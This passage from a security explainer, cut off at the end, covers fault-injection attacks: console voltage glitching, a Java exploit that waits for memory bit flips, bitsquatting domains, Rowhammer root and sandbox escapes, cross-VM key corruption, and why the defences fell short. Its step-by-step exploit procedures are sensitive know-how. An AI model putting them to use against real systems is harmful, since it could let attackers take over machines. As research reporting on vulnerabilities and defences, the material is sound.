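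*The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, GliGli's own account on Free60, gives an average success rate of 25% per try, so an attacker needs four tries on average and has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. An unmodified console gives up after five failed starts, so the hackers reprogrammed its power-management chip to restart it indefinitely. Most successful starts came within 30 seconds of switching on, but some took a few minutes.

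All earlier attacks on the console had depended on a flaw in two old versions of its hypervisor, and Microsoft had blocked both versions by then. GliGli knew of no useful flaw in the newer ones. On the slimmer model of the console, the stage he attacked didn't check the one-time fuses with which Microsoft could disable old software, so Microsoft couldn't disable that stage with an update.

### The Xbox One and newer processors

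Microsoft designed the start-up code of the Xbox One, released in November 2013, to resist glitching. The code sits in read-only memory inside a security processor on the console's main chip, which AMD made. According to the abstract of Markus Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the code was meant to survive several targeted glitches, with pauses of random length, redundant checks and circuits that detect irregularities. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts its size at only about 19 kilobytes of instructions.

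Gaasedelen defeated it in 2026 with two voltage glitches in a single start-up. The first made the processor skip the loop that sets up memory protection, which would have stopped it from running data as code. The second hit while the processor was copying the next program's header from storage. It corrupted the values that the processor restores after the copy, including the address at which to continue, so the processor jumped to data that Gaasedelen had supplied. All this happened before the signature checks, so the strength of the signatures didn't matter.

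Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one start-up in 10,000. If a start-up took one second, the average wait would be just under three hours. Finding settings that worked this often took much longer, up to millions of restarts.

The attack gives control over every later layer of the console's software and lets its owner decrypt games and system software, according to an account that Schneier (2026) reprints in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*. Microsoft cannot patch the affected consoles because the code is part of the silicon, but the attack works only on early Xbox One hardware. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it the first public and reproducible bypass since the console's launch. Microsoft had already released a successor by then, so the defences lasted for the console's commercial life.

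In the December 2025 talk *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths*, tihmstar described setting out to glitch another AMD security processor, of the kind in the PlayStation 5, and finding software bugs instead. Those bugs led to others, and eventually to the highest privilege level on the chip's most secure core, so a software bug may still be an easier way into a secure processor than a glitch. King of Computer Media's *German security researchers have successfully bypassed the PS5’s security mechanisms* (2026) reports that tihmstar found it much harder to disturb code in read-only memory than code in SRAM.

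### How the defences have fared

Many chips have sensors that restart them when the voltage or clock goes out of range, but ordinary use also produces odd voltages and clock signals. Anderson and Kuhn describe one family of smartcard processors with a circuit to detect a slow clock, because attackers slow the clock to step through a program. The clock fluctuated so wildly whenever a card powered up that the circuit kept raising false alarms. The card's operating system stopped using the circuit. Application programmers could still switch it on, but few did.

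Designers made many voltage sensors ignore very short pulses to keep the cards reliable, but attackers use those pulses to cause glitches. Kömmerling and Kuhn found similar gaps in clock sensors. Some missed a single pulse that was too short, and others worked perfectly at normal voltage but missed a clock glitch that coincided with a suitable change in power.

Programmers can repeat an important check so that an attacker can't bypass it by skipping one instruction. If each glitch works 25% of the time and the two are independent, the attacker needs an average of 16 tries instead of four to get past both checks. That alone wouldn't deter someone whose console restarts automatically. Redundant checks are older than smartcards. Anderson and Kuhn cite a Cambridge computer scientist who recalled that hardware in the 1950s was so unreliable that a careful programmer would cut a number down to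 three bits and then check that it did not exceed seven.

Kömmerling and Kuhn doubted that software alone could do much against glitches. For some widely used processors, they had found glitches that moved the program forward by one instruction and changed nothing else. An attacker with such a glitch can choose which of the card's instructions to run and skip the checks, however many there are. Repeated checks also protect only the steps the programmer thought to repeat. Gaasedelen got past the Xbox One's repeated checks by attacking other steps.

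Random delays make it harder to time a glitch to hit a chosen instruction. But a chip's power consumption changes with the instructions it carries out, so an attacker who measures it can often tell when a delay has ended. Kömmerling and Kuhn warned in 1999 that, for this reason, a few delays would not be enough. Gaasedelen timed his glitches on the Xbox One partly by measuring power consumption, despite the console's random pauses.

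Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed randomising the clock so that the chip randomly skips about three out of every four ticks. After 1,000 ticks the processor has completed about 250 steps, but the attacker can't be sure of the exact number. Under the binomial distribution they use, a glitch at any one tick has at most about a 0.7% chance of hitting the 250th step. The chip also has to draw a realistic amount of power during the skipped ticks, or the attacker can see which ones they are. This is a much better defence than a few pauses, though 0.7% is not far below the 1% that Gaasedelen worked with.

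### What the attacker needs

An attacker must search for a working glitch on each type of chip, and often again for each version of its software. The search requires a visible sign of success and a range of timings small enough to cover. Lu (2019), in *Glitching a $20k Piece of History*, had trouble with both on a Sony device that spent 99% of its start-up time waiting for storage. Lu could not see where the signature was in the mostly encrypted data, and judged a blind search for the right moment practically infeasible.

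Physical glitching also requires unsupervised access to the device. Anderson and Kuhn regard whether an attacker can get such access as the critical question in judging any tamper-resistant product. A bank can keep its security equipment in a guarded computer room and watch the service engineers, whereas a pay-TV company mails its cards to the people most likely to attack them. Much of the computer industry could therefore treat glitching as a problem for card and console makers, until researchers found ways to cause voltage faults from software.

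## Can an attacker profit from errors that nobody causes?

An attacker who can't tamper with a computer can still wait for it to make an error, as eavesdroppers could with the web servers whose natural errors leaked TLS keys. But a single computer rarely makes an error, and most errors are useless to an attacker. In 2003, Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that could exploit most of the errors that hit it. In 2011, Artem Dinaburg instead collected the few useful errors from computers all over the world.

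### A Java program that waits for a flipped bit

Java programs often came from strangers. A web page could include an applet, a small program that ran on the visitor's computer with no access to files. The Java virtual machine runs such programs in the same memory as its own trusted code and relies on type checking to keep the two apart.

A pointer is a stored memory address, and its type determines what kind of object the program may expect there, and so what each of the object's fields contains. Before a program starts, a verifier checks that the program never uses a pointer of one type as if it had another. But the verifier checks only once, and a bit may flip afterwards.

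Govindavajhala and Appel's program passes the check honestly. It defines two classes of object, A and B, which are the same size and differ in two fields. In simplified form:

| Field | In an A object | In a B object |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | pointers to an A object | pointers to an A object |
| 3 | **b**, a pointer to a B object | **a3**, a pointer to an A object |
| 4, 5 | pointers to an A object | pointers to an A object |
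| 6 | **i**, a whole number | **a6**, a pointer to an A object |
| 7 | pointer to an A object | pointer to an A object |

The attack then has four steps:

1. The program creates a single A object, at address x, and fills the rest of its memory with B objects. It sets every pointer to an A object to x.
2. It reads all these pointers over and over and checks that each still equals x.
3. A bit flips in one of them. The damaged pointer still has the type "pointer to an A object", but it now leads to one of the B objects.
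4. The program reads field 3 at the new address. The verifier approved this on the assumption that field 3 would be a pointer to a B object. In fact it is a3, which contains x.

The program now has two pointers, p and q, that both contain x. The virtual machine treats p as a pointer to an A object and q as a pointer to a B object.

Because of how the objects are laid out, the program could exploit a flip in up to 26 of a pointer's 32 bits. The real objects took up about 1,024 bytes each, a power of two, so a flip in one of the higher bits of an address moves it by a whole number of objects. A flip in a lower bit moves it inside the A object or a neighbour, but the program usually still finds a copy of x when it reads field 3 from there. A flip in the top four bits gives an address outside the program's memory, and a flip in the bottom two gives one in the middle of a word.

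### From two pointers to any address

Field 6 is a number when the program goes through p and a pointer when it goes through q. The program can therefore write an address as a number and then use it as a pointer, which Java's rules exist to prevent. Two lines are enough to write any value anywhere in the virtual machine's memory:

```
p.i = address - 24
q.a6.i = value
```

Field 6 is 24 bytes from the start of an object, so to change the word at address 5,000, the program stores 5,000 - 24 = 4,976 in p.i. The same word is also q.a6, which the program treats as a pointer to an A object. It follows that pointer to a supposed object at 4,976 and writes its value to field 6, which is at address 5,000.

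The virtual machine keeps an object called the security manager, and one of its fields determines whether untrusted programs may open files. The attacker can change that field. To gain more control, the attacker can fill an array with machine code and redirect one of the virtual machine's own function calls to it.

### The odds of winning before a crash

The share of single-bit errors that the program can exploit is

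(objects × pointers per object × usable bits per pointer) ÷ total bits of memory

On a machine with 1 GB of memory, IBM's virtual machine had a 467 MB address space containing 422,066 objects with 249 pointers each. Each pointer had 26 usable bits, so usable bits made up 70% of the address space.

A natural error may also hit the operating system or another program. To simulate this, Govindavajhala and Appel flipped random bits anywhere in the 128 megabytes of memory on a smaller machine, where the attack program could fill at most 60% of it. The formula predicted a 32% success rate, and the program took over the virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials, or 33%. With Sun's virtual machine, it succeeded in 112 of 292 trials, or 38%.

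Most of the other flips did nothing, so the attacker could wait for another. About 400 crashed the virtual machine or the whole computer. Let p be the chance that an error gives the attacker control and q the chance that it causes a crash. The attacker may win on the first error, or on the second if the first did nothing, and so on:

p + (1 − p − q) × p + (1 − p − q)² × p + … = p ÷ (p + q)

With 998 wins and 400 crashes, this is 998 ÷ 1,398, or 71.4%.

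Most crashes occur when the program follows a damaged pointer to an invalid address. To avoid these crashes, the attacker can have the program compare the pointer with the addresses of all its B objects and follow it only if one matches. The program then exploits only about 22% of flips instead of 33%, but crashes become so rare that its chance of exploiting a flip before crashing rises to 93.7%.

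Earlier researchers had asked how often a random error would break a program that wasn't designed to exploit such errors. In *An experimental study of security vulnerabilities caused by errors*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2001) flipped single bits in the login code of two common server programs, FTP and SSH. Among the errors that took effect, 1–2% left a lasting security hole and 43–62% crashed the program. The holes arose partly because Intel's conditional branch instructions can differ by a single bit, so one flip can turn "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal". The login code made up only 2–8% of each program, so an error at a random place in the code was far less likely to create a security hole. Govindavajhala and Appel put that probability at about 0.1% for SSH.

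The 0.1% refers to errors in SSH's code and the 70% to errors in the Java program's address space, so they aren't strictly comparable. Even so, most of the gap comes from letting the attacker write the program. Two years before the attack, *JVM Susceptibility to Memory Errors* (Chen, Messer and colleagues, 2001) had studied the same faults in the same kind of software as an availability problem, because such errors typically brought down the whole system.

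### Speeding things up with a lamp

Govindavajhala and Appel expected a desktop computer to go several months without an error. An attacker with physical access might not want to wait that long, so they looked for ways to cause errors from outside. Alpha particles would not get through the casing, and a dentist's X-ray machine would be too weak. A neutron source of the kind used in oil exploration would probably work, but they noted that one might be hard to get, so they chose heat.

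In their first attempts, the lamp heated the memory chips to about 100 °C and corrupted up to ten words at once, with about ten wrong bits in each. This often crashed the operating system and ruined its files on disk, so they ran the computer from a CD. They then put the bulb about two centimetres from the chips and controlled its power to raise the temperature gradually until single errors appeared. A successful attack took about a minute of heating. It worked on both IBM's and Sun's virtual machines, and the success rate in about 15 trials on IBM's roughly matched the predicted 71%.

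Fifteen trials are too few to confirm that figure precisely, and the experiment was easier than a real attack because the computer's case was open. Heating a closed desktop might well make the processor fail before the memory.

Without a lamp, the attacker needs many computers. Govindavajhala and Appel suggested hiding the program in an application that already used a lot of memory, since few users would notice. If each computer had one error every six months, 1,000 computers running the program continuously would have five or six errors a day between them. At a success rate of 33%, the attacker would take over nearly two computers a day.

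The wait may be much shorter on a computer with a defective memory cell. If the cell is stuck at the wrong value for one of the useful bits, the program will find a damaged pointer as soon as it reads its memory back. Such computers are common. Gabriele Svelto of Mozilla posted in March 2026 that about 25,000 of the 470,000 crash reports Firefox had received in a week showed signs of a flipped bit, and that affected machines very often had just one bad bit in their memory.

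ECC memory would correct nearly all of these errors, but most PCs did not have it. Govindavajhala and Appel suspected the reason was price. If memory accounted for a quarter of a PC's cost, ECC would add about 3% to the total, probably more than the assembler's profit. They wanted computers with ECC to respond to a sudden rise in corrected errors by shutting down or stopping untrusted programs, because someone might be heating the memory, hoping to cause an error too large to correct.

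### Domain names one bit apart

Dinaburg's attack doesn't require the victim to run anything. Computers store a domain name as a row of bytes, one for each character. A single flipped bit turns the letter r into the digit 2:

```
r   01110010
2   00110010
```

If a memory error flips one bit of the r in a stored copy of microsoft.com, the computer can look up mic2osoft.com and send its request to whoever owns that name. Dinaburg called registering such names "bitsquatting". He estimated that computers and phones without ECC had 614,400 memory errors an hour worldwide. Very few of these errors hit a domain name, but a great many machines have the names of the most popular sites in memory at any moment.

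Dinaburg registered about 30 such names and recorded the traffic for seven to eight months. *Bitsquatting* (Nikiforakis, Van Acker and colleagues, 2013) reports that the names received 52,317 requests from 12,949 internet addresses, an average of 59 different addresses a day. According to Schultz (2013), a researcher at Cisco, most went to variants of fbcdn.net, which delivers Facebook's images and other content. The abstract of Dinaburg's Black Hat talk, *Bit-squatting* (2011), also mentions requests for Windows updates. A computer that requests an update from an attacker's server may give the attacker a way in, although checking the update's digital signature should stop the computer from installing a fake.

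A single flip can cause many of these requests. If a bit flips in a link on a web page that a server keeps in memory, every visitor receives the wrong link until the server reloads the page. The servers that translate domain names into addresses also store their answers, so an error in a stored answer may misdirect many people.

### How much of the traffic came from flipped bits?

People mistype addresses far more often than memory corrupts them, and some of the errors in bitsquatting experiments are certainly human. In *Bitsquatting Windows.com*, _mattata (2021) describes buying 14 of the 32 valid domain names one bit away from windows.com for about $126, and being most surprised by how much traffic came from misspellings.

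Addresses that only machines use are better evidence. Cisco's *Examining the Bitsquatting Attack Surface* (2013) notes that the letter n and the dot differ by one bit, so s.ytimg.com, a server for YouTube's images, can become snytimg.com. Cisco received requests for images at that name, and the requests listed a YouTube page as the source of the link. Nobody types such an address, and a mistake in YouTube's own page would have sent far more people there, so flipped bits are by far the best explanation.

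ICANN's *BitSquatting* (2026), a set of slides for a technical meeting in Seville that June, describes a newer experiment with 17 domain names. The presenter tried to choose names in which the replacement letter was far from the original on the keyboard, such as microsont.com for microsoft.com. The slides report 54,146 requests in a month and 18 days, excluding automated scrapers and some other traffic. Many were for long machine-generated names, such as msedge.b.tlu.dl.delivery.mp.microsont.com.

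In some of the connections, the visiting software reached the lookalike's server but gave the correct name, such as microsoft.com, when it began the encrypted session. This rules out a user who mistyped the address, because the software would then have given the mistyped name, but it doesn't rule out a wrong entry in some network's settings. One such connection, logged in May 2025, also delivered Microsoft login cookies. An ordinary browser would have stopped when the server failed to prove that it was microsoft.com, so this visitor was probably a program that didn't check.

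Some of ICANN's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Lookups of cxase.com, one bit away from the bank's chase.com, included names imitating the US tax authority and turned out to be left over from an old phishing campaign. The slides also present a garbled download link as an example of many bits flipping together, with "thank-you" changed to "tnank-you", "zh" to "zn" and "download" to "downioad". Each change requires two flipped bits, and the same two bits would have to flip in both h's. The letters look alike, so a more likely cause is software that misread the link from an image.

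Request counts can also exaggerate the number of errors. In 14 days, _mattata's server received 199,180 requests for the time from Windows computers, but they came from only 626 addresses, an average of about 318 each. Windows retries when it gets no answer. A computer that requests the wrong name for days has probably stored it in its settings, where a flipped bit or an administrator's mistake could have put it.

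The network is an unlikely source of these errors. *Observations on Checksum Errors in DNS UDP Messages* (Wessels, 2011) examined 13 billion domain lookups that reached Verisign, which runs the .com registry. Checksums, which reveal most damage in transit, were wrong in about one in 100,000 lookups. Only a tenth of those looked like single flipped bits, and they clustered in certain bit positions and certain senders, which random transmission errors would not do. Wessels also notes that 96% of the errors in Dinaburg's data had happened before the lookup began.

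A good test would compare domain names one bit away from the original with names two or three bits away that users are equally unlikely to type by mistake. If both kinds received the same traffic, flipped bits would explain little of it. Cisco, _mattata and ICANN report no such comparison. The YouTube requests are strong evidence that bitsquatting works, but the published totals are best read as upper limits on how many requests flipped bits caused.

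### Who made money from it

Nikiforakis and colleagues studied whether domain speculators believed that bitsquatting works, not whether it does. For 270 days from August 2011, they checked every valid domain name one bit away from those of the 500 most popular sites and found 5,366 in use. Some would also have attracted ordinary typing mistakes, but 71.8% could not result from hitting a neighbouring key on any of three common keyboard layouts. Registrations of names unlikely to be typing mistakes jumped in the second half of 2011, just after Dinaburg's talk.

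At least half of the 5,366 domain names showed advertisements through companies that specialise in unused domains. Others sent visitors on to the site they wanted, but with a code that earned the squatter a commission. One squatter registered 49 variants of huffingtonpost.com overnight. Visitors to those sites saw a warning that their hardware was faulty and links to buy a new Apple computer or phone from Amazon, which also earned the squatter a commission. A few sites offered malicious software.

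Some speculators had registered such domains earlier. Cisco found that someone had registered wwwnfacebook.com, with an n in place of the first dot, in 2009. Schultz thinks such buyers had noticed the traffic without knowing its cause. They could still profit from the errors, just as a squatter today can register names that AI models invent without knowing why the models invent them.

Most of them seem to have gone little further than advertising. In 2013 Cisco saw no sign that attackers had widely adopted bitsquatting. *Squatspotting*, a much larger survey by Wung, Kranig and colleagues, found 2.3 million lookalike names in use in 2024 and classed only 0.24% as malicious, but it did not separate bitsquatting from other small changes to a name.

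A company can buy the neighbouring names itself, but a typical nine-letter .com name has 41 of them. Cisco suggests writing domain names in capitals inside web pages, which doesn't affect the lookup but prevents some of the flips. A capital N, for example, is more than one bit away from a dot. Encryption helps if the error happens during the lookup, because the browser still checks for microsoft.com and rejects any server that can't prove it has that name. But if the bit flipped earlier, as in 96% of Dinaburg's cases, the browser checks for mic2osoft.com, and the owner of that name can obtain a genuine certificate for it.

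## How does reading memory flip bits next to it, and how did that give control of a computer?

An attacker who relies on natural memory errors may wait months for one. Rowhammer lets an ordinary program cause errors in other programs' memory just by reading its own memory very fast. In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that most of the memory modules they tested had this weakness. Nine months later, two other researchers used it to take over a Linux computer.

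### Rows, banks and the row buffer

Each row of DRAM has a wire called the wordline, which controls a switching transistor in every cell of the row. To activate, or open, a row, the chip raises the voltage on its wordline, which connects every capacitor in the row to the row buffer. This drains the capacitors, so the row buffer records their values and immediately writes the charge back. The chip can then answer further reads of that row from the buffer. When the processor needs a different row, the chip lowers the wordline's voltage to close the first row and then opens the other.

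Rows are grouped into banks, each with its own row buffer. A typical 2 GB module of the time had eight banks of 32,768 rows, and each row held 8 KB.

Refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it. The row buffer reads the weakened charge and restores it to full strength. In DDR3, the main type of memory in those years, a cell has to hold its value for only 64 milliseconds between refreshes.

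### Why repeated activation drains the neighbours

Each activation raises and lowers the voltage on a wordline. Kim and colleagues found that when this happens many times in quick succession, some cells in the adjacent rows leak charge much faster than usual. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, the row buffer reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength. This disturbance error, like other soft errors, lasts until the next write.

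The researchers could not examine the circuits inside the chips, so they offered three hypotheses about the leak. A changing voltage on one wordline may induce a small voltage on the next and partly turn on its switches. Charge may flow through tiny conductive bridges between parts that should be separate, or high-energy electrons may stray from the busy row into its neighbours. Mutlu and Kim report that at least two major manufacturers have confirmed all three as possible causes.

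Whatever the mechanism, the cells lose charge and almost never gain it. Some cells store a 1 as charge and others store a 1 as the absence of charge. In one module, more than 99% of flips were in the direction expected from charge loss for that type of cell. A given cell therefore nearly always flips in only one direction, so an attacker must first make sure it holds the value it can flip from.

Few of the vulnerable cells were among those that leak fastest in normal use. In one module, only 700 of about a million leaky cells also suffered disturbance errors, so a search for leaky cells would have missed nearly all the vulnerable ones. Warming or cooling the modules by 20 °C changed the number of errors by less than 15%.

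### A loop that only reads

A program can't hammer a row just by reading one address again and again. The processor keeps a copy of recently used data in its cache, so later reads don't reach the DRAM at all. Even without the cache, the chip would answer them from the row buffer and never reopen the row. Kim and colleagues avoided both problems with a loop that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

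```
1  read address X
2  read address Y
3  remove X from the cache
4  remove Y from the cache
5  go to 1
```

X and Y are in different rows of the same bank. Every read forces the bank to close one row and open the other, so the loop activates both rows as fast as the memory allows. On Intel and AMD processors, any program can use CLFLUSH, the instruction that removes data from the cache.

The loop flipped between about 16,000 and 23,000 bits across a whole 2 GB module on three Intel processors. It flipped 59 on an AMD processor, which accessed the memory about half as fast. A version that read only one address flipped none, which confirmed that the activations caused the flips, rather than the reads.

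The loop never writes anything and reads only addresses it has permission to read, so the operating system's permission checks don't stop it.

### Which modules were vulnerable

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by connecting memory modules to eight boards with reprogrammable chips, which let them control the timing of every access. They put the boards in a heated chamber at 50 °C. In a typical test, they filled a module with a known pattern, activated the same row every 55 nanoseconds for at least a full refresh interval, and then read the whole module back. They repeated this for every row.

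The researchers tested 129 modules from the three major manufacturers, made between 2008 and 2014, and found errors in 110. The earliest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. In the worst 2 GB modules, about 10 million cells, or one in 1,700, could flip.

The researchers studied three of the worst modules more closely. The most sensitive needed 139,000 activations within a refresh interval to produce an error, and the others needed 155,000 and 284,000. At one activation every 55 nanoseconds, 139,000 take 7.6 milliseconds, so an attacker could make more than eight times that many within a normal refresh interval. Refreshing more often would help, but the most vulnerable modules would need a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds. The memory would then spend 11–35% of its time on refreshes, compared with 1.4–4.5% at the normal rate.

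SEC-DED memory was not enough protection either. In the most sensitive module, 181,856 of the 64-bit words contained two vulnerable cells, which the code cannot correct if both flip, and 2,266 contained three or four, where it may fail to detect the errors.

The most useful result for an attacker was that the errors were repeatable. When the researchers ran the same test ten times on three modules, 73–78% of the cells that flipped at all flipped every time, and only 3–5% flipped just once. An attacker can therefore find a weak cell, decide what to put there, and flip it later.

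### A defence based on chance

Of the seven remedies that Kim and colleagues considered, they recommended one of their own, PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation). Each time the memory controller closes a row, it has a small probability p of also refreshing a neighbour, chosen at random from the two. Any particular neighbour thus has a probability of p ÷ 2. The chance that it gets no refresh during N activations is

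(1 − p ÷ 2)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this is about 1.9 × 10⁻²². An attacker who hammered a row continuously for a year, or about 490 million refresh intervals, would have about one chance in 10 trillion of causing an error. The controller doesn't need to count activations or store which rows are busy. In simulations with p raised to 0.005, PARA slowed programs by 0.2% on average.

The controller needs to know which rows are physically next to each other, so the researchers urged manufacturers to disclose this. The protection also depends heavily on N, so chips that flip bits after fewer activations need a larger p. If 10,000 activations were enough to flip a bit, p = 0.001 would leave the attacker a 0.7% chance in each refresh interval, which is enough to succeed within seconds.

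Kim and colleagues warned that an attacker might develop their loop into a way to take control of a system, but they left that work to others.

### Page tables

Seaborn and Dullien built two working attacks and published them in March 2015 on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. The more powerful one starts as an ordinary Linux program and gains access to all of the computer's memory by corrupting a page table.

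Each program uses its own set of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory addresses in blocks of 4 KB called pages. The kernel stores the translations in page tables. Each page table is one page long and has 512 entries of 64 bits. An entry contains the number of a physical page and other information, such as whether the program may write to that page.

A program can't access another program's memory because none of its page table entries point to it, and only the kernel may change those entries. If a program could edit its own page tables, it could add an entry for any page of the machine's memory.

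Some bit flips in an entry are useless because they make it point to a page that doesn't exist. The page number occupies bits 12 to 51. Suppose an entry points to physical page 1,000. If bit 12 flips, the lowest bit of the page number changes and the entry points to page 1,001, which exists. If bit 51 flips from 0 to 1, the page number increases by 2³⁹, to about 550 billion. A computer would need more than two million gigabytes of memory to have that page. With 8 GB of memory, page numbers need 21 bits, so flips in about a third of the entry's 64 bits lead to a page that exists.

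### Taking over the machine

The attack works as follows:

1. The program takes a large block of memory, hammers random pairs of addresses in it, and checks for flipped bits. It skips those in useless positions, such as bit 51.
2. When it finds a useful one, it keeps the page with the weak cell and the pages it was hammering, and gives the rest back.
3. It maps one file into its virtual memory over and over. The file's data take up space only once, but each mapping needs new page tables. On the test machine, the program could fill 3 GB with page tables in about three seconds.
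4. Partway through, it gives back the page with the weak cell. The kernel needs free pages for page tables at that moment, so it will probably use this one.
5. The program hammers the same addresses again. The weak cell flips, and an entry in the page table now contains a different page number. Because page tables fill most of the memory, the entry probably now leads to another of the program's own page tables.
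6. Every page of the file begins with a marker value. The program searches its virtual memory for a page without the marker. If that page looks like a page table, the program can now read and edit the table like ordinary data.
7. It writes the number of any physical page into the table and can then read or change that page.

Finally, Seaborn and Dullien overwrote the start of ping, a network tool that Linux runs with root privileges no matter who starts it. When they ran ping, their code ran as root.

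Seaborn and Dullien cite Govindavajhala and Appel's Java attack, which also filled memory with copies of one useful data structure. The Java attack had to work with a flip in almost any bit, whereas the Rowhammer attack tests the cell in advance and needs only one useful bit position. The Rowhammer attack also defeats the kernel, not just a virtual machine.

Seaborn and Dullien tested the attack on a lightly loaded machine, and some attempts fail and need repeating. *Drammer* (van der Veen, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2016) points out that such an attack may also corrupt unrelated data and crash the system.

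### Escaping the browser's sandbox

The other Project Zero attack was on Native Client, a system that let Google's Chrome browser run fast machine code from untrusted developers. Native Client checked the code before running it and allowed only instructions classed as safe. Like Java's verifier, it relied on the code not changing afterwards.

The attacking program filled 250 MB with copies of an approved sequence of instructions for jumping to another part of the program. It hammered this memory and checked its own code for changes. One flipped bit could make the jump take its destination from a register (a small store inside the processor) that Native Client had not restricted. The program could then jump into the middle of an approved instruction, where the remaining bytes formed a forbidden one. It could exploit 13% of the possible flips in the sequence, and it kept hammering after any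 other flip.

Google responded by banning CLFLUSH from Native Client programs. Linux could not do the same for ordinary programs, because the kernel had no way to disable the instruction on those processors.

### Hammering from both sides

Kim and colleagues' loop hammers a row on one side of the victim. Dullien improved on this by hammering both neighbours. To flip bits in row 500, for example, the program alternates between rows 499 and 501, so every activation disturbs row 500. On many machines, this "double-sided hammering" was the only way to get flips in a reasonable time, and on one fragile machine it flipped more than 25 bits in a single row.

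The attacker has to know which addresses lie in the neighbouring rows. On a machine with 16 banks, two random addresses have only a 1 in 16 chance of even being in the same bank. Seaborn and Dullien hammered at various distances from a victim page on one laptop model to find which distance was most likely to cause flips. The best was 256 KB on either side, which also worked well on other laptops from the same maker.

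Seaborn and Dullien used the simpler, random method to test 29 laptops, and 15 had bit flips. They note that these figures don't give a reliable estimate for laptops in general. Ten of the 15 were the same model. Results also varied within that model: of six made in 2013 with memory from the same vendor, two had flips and four did not.

A test that finds no bit flips doesn't prove that a machine is safe. On one laptop, double-sided hammering flipped a bit in less than five minutes. After the researchers updated its BIOS, the built-in software that configures the memory at start-up, bits flipped only after almost 40 minutes of hammering, so a half-hour test would have found nothing. The update had probably slowed the attack by making refreshes more frequent.

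### Web pages

Seaborn and Dullien worried that a web page might be able to hammer memory without CLFLUSH. A few months later, *Rowhammer.js* (Gruss, Maurice and Mangard, 2015) showed that it could. Addresses are divided into groups that each share a few slots in the processor's cache, so a program can push an address out of the cache by reading enough others from its group. Web pages can do this in JavaScript.

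Gruss and colleagues flipped bits from JavaScript on a laptop with its default settings. On another machine, they first had to roughly triple the refresh interval. Without that change, even the CLFLUSH instruction caused no repeatable flips. Their full attack, on Firefox under Linux, could take several hours, and the victim had to keep the page open throughout, so it was a weak threat to people browsing the web. But the method made Google's ban on CLFLUSH ineffective.

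A later talk abstract from the CCC, a German hackers' association, described the Dedup Est Machina attack. The attack used Rowhammer from JavaScript to take over Microsoft's Edge browser without exploiting a software bug.

### Phones

Van der Veen and colleagues found Rowhammer bit flips in 17 of 21 phones with 32-bit processors and one of six with 64-bit processors, although researchers had doubted that phones could access memory fast enough. Fifteen of the 32-bit phones were Nexus 5s that had been used heavily in earlier research, so the sample is weak evidence about phones in general.

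Their attack let an app with no special permissions gain root access to an Android phone. It also relied less on luck than the Project Zero attack, which filled memory with page tables. The app used up all the free memory blocks of certain sizes and then released one that contained a weak cell, so the kernel had to put the next page table there. The attack took less than 20 seconds on one phone, and the researchers estimated that it would take a little over 15 minutes on the slowest.

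### Shared cloud machines

Cloud companies run virtual machines for different customers on the same physical computer. To save memory, some hosts look for identical pages in different virtual machines and keep only one copy. *Flip Feng Shui* (Razavi, Gras and colleagues, 2016) used this to corrupt data in another customer's machine. The attacker finds a page with a weak cell and fills it with an exact copy of a page in the victim's memory. If the host keeps the attacker's copy, both machines share the page with the weak cell. The host normally makes a separate copy when either customer writes to the page, but hammering flips the bit without a write, so both machines keep sharing the corrupted page.

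The researchers chose a page that lists the public keys of people allowed to log in over SSH. As in the Bellcore attack, one wrong bit breaks RSA, but here the wrong bit is in the public number N. Changing it makes N more like a random number, which often has small factors and so is much easier to factor. Razavi and colleagues estimate that a single flip makes a key of 1,024 to 2,048 bits easy to factor in 12–22% of cases, and an attacker can usually choose from many flips. The attacker then calculates a private key to match the damaged public key and logs in. The attack worked on the first attempt in 252 of 300 trials. The median time was 5.3 minutes, and every successful attack finished within 12.6 minutes.

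The same method turns bitsquatting into a deliberate attack. Razavi and colleagues flipped one bit in the address a victim's machine used for software updates, changing ubuntu.com to ubunvu.com, which they had registered. A signature check would have rejected their fake update, so they also flipped a bit in the public key for that check and calculated the matching private key. The victim's machine installed their package without a warning, less than ten minutes after the attack began.

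Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, in *One Bit Flips, One Cloud Flops*, went further on machines that used Xen paravirtualisation, an older technique in which each virtual machine helps to manage its own page tables. From one virtual machine, they could read and write any page of the physical computer's memory. They stole a web server's private key and logged in to another customer's machine without the right password. Both attacks required vulnerable memory, and they didn't measure how many cloud servers had it. They nevertheless recommended that cloud companies stop using paravirtualisation, which was still common on Amazon's cloud at the time.

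## Why have the repairs for Rowhammer not held?

The industry has tried three main repairs for Rowhammer: refreshing memory more often, correcting the flipped bits, and watching for frequently accessed rows and refreshing their neighbours early. Each relied on an assumption about how an attacker would hammer or how many bits would flip at once. Researchers have since found attacks that violate those assumptions, first on ordinary computers and then on graphics cards.

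### Faster refresh

Refreshing memory more often leaves an attacker time for fewer activations between refreshes, but this helps only if the neighbouring rows can withstand the activations that still fit. The most sensitive DDR3 module that Kim and colleagues studied needed 139,000 activations to flip a bit. Newer chips have smaller cells packed closer together, and *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites minimums of about 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type of memory.

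At 55 nanoseconds each, 10,000 activations take 0.55 milliseconds. To prevent that many between refreshes, the memory would have to refresh every row about 116 times as often as the usual once every 64 milliseconds. Refreshes already take up at least 1.4% of the memory's time, so 116 times as many would take more than 100% of it. A smaller increase slows an attack but can't guarantee that it fails.

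### Error-correcting codes

SEC-DED is adequate only if errors are rare and independent, since three flips in one word can get past it. But an attacker hammering blindly would usually cause two flips in a word before finding three, and the hardware would detect those two flips and might stop the machine.

An attack called ECCploit got round this on DDR3 server memory by finding the weak cells one at a time. The attacker can disable a weak cell by storing the value it can't flip from. The method, which Lin and colleagues later adapted for *GPUThor*, works roughly like this:

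1. The attacker sets up a word so that at most one of its weak cells can flip, and hammers it.
2. If the cell flips, the ECC corrects it and the program reads the right data. The correction takes extra time, though, so a slow read reveals that there was a flip.
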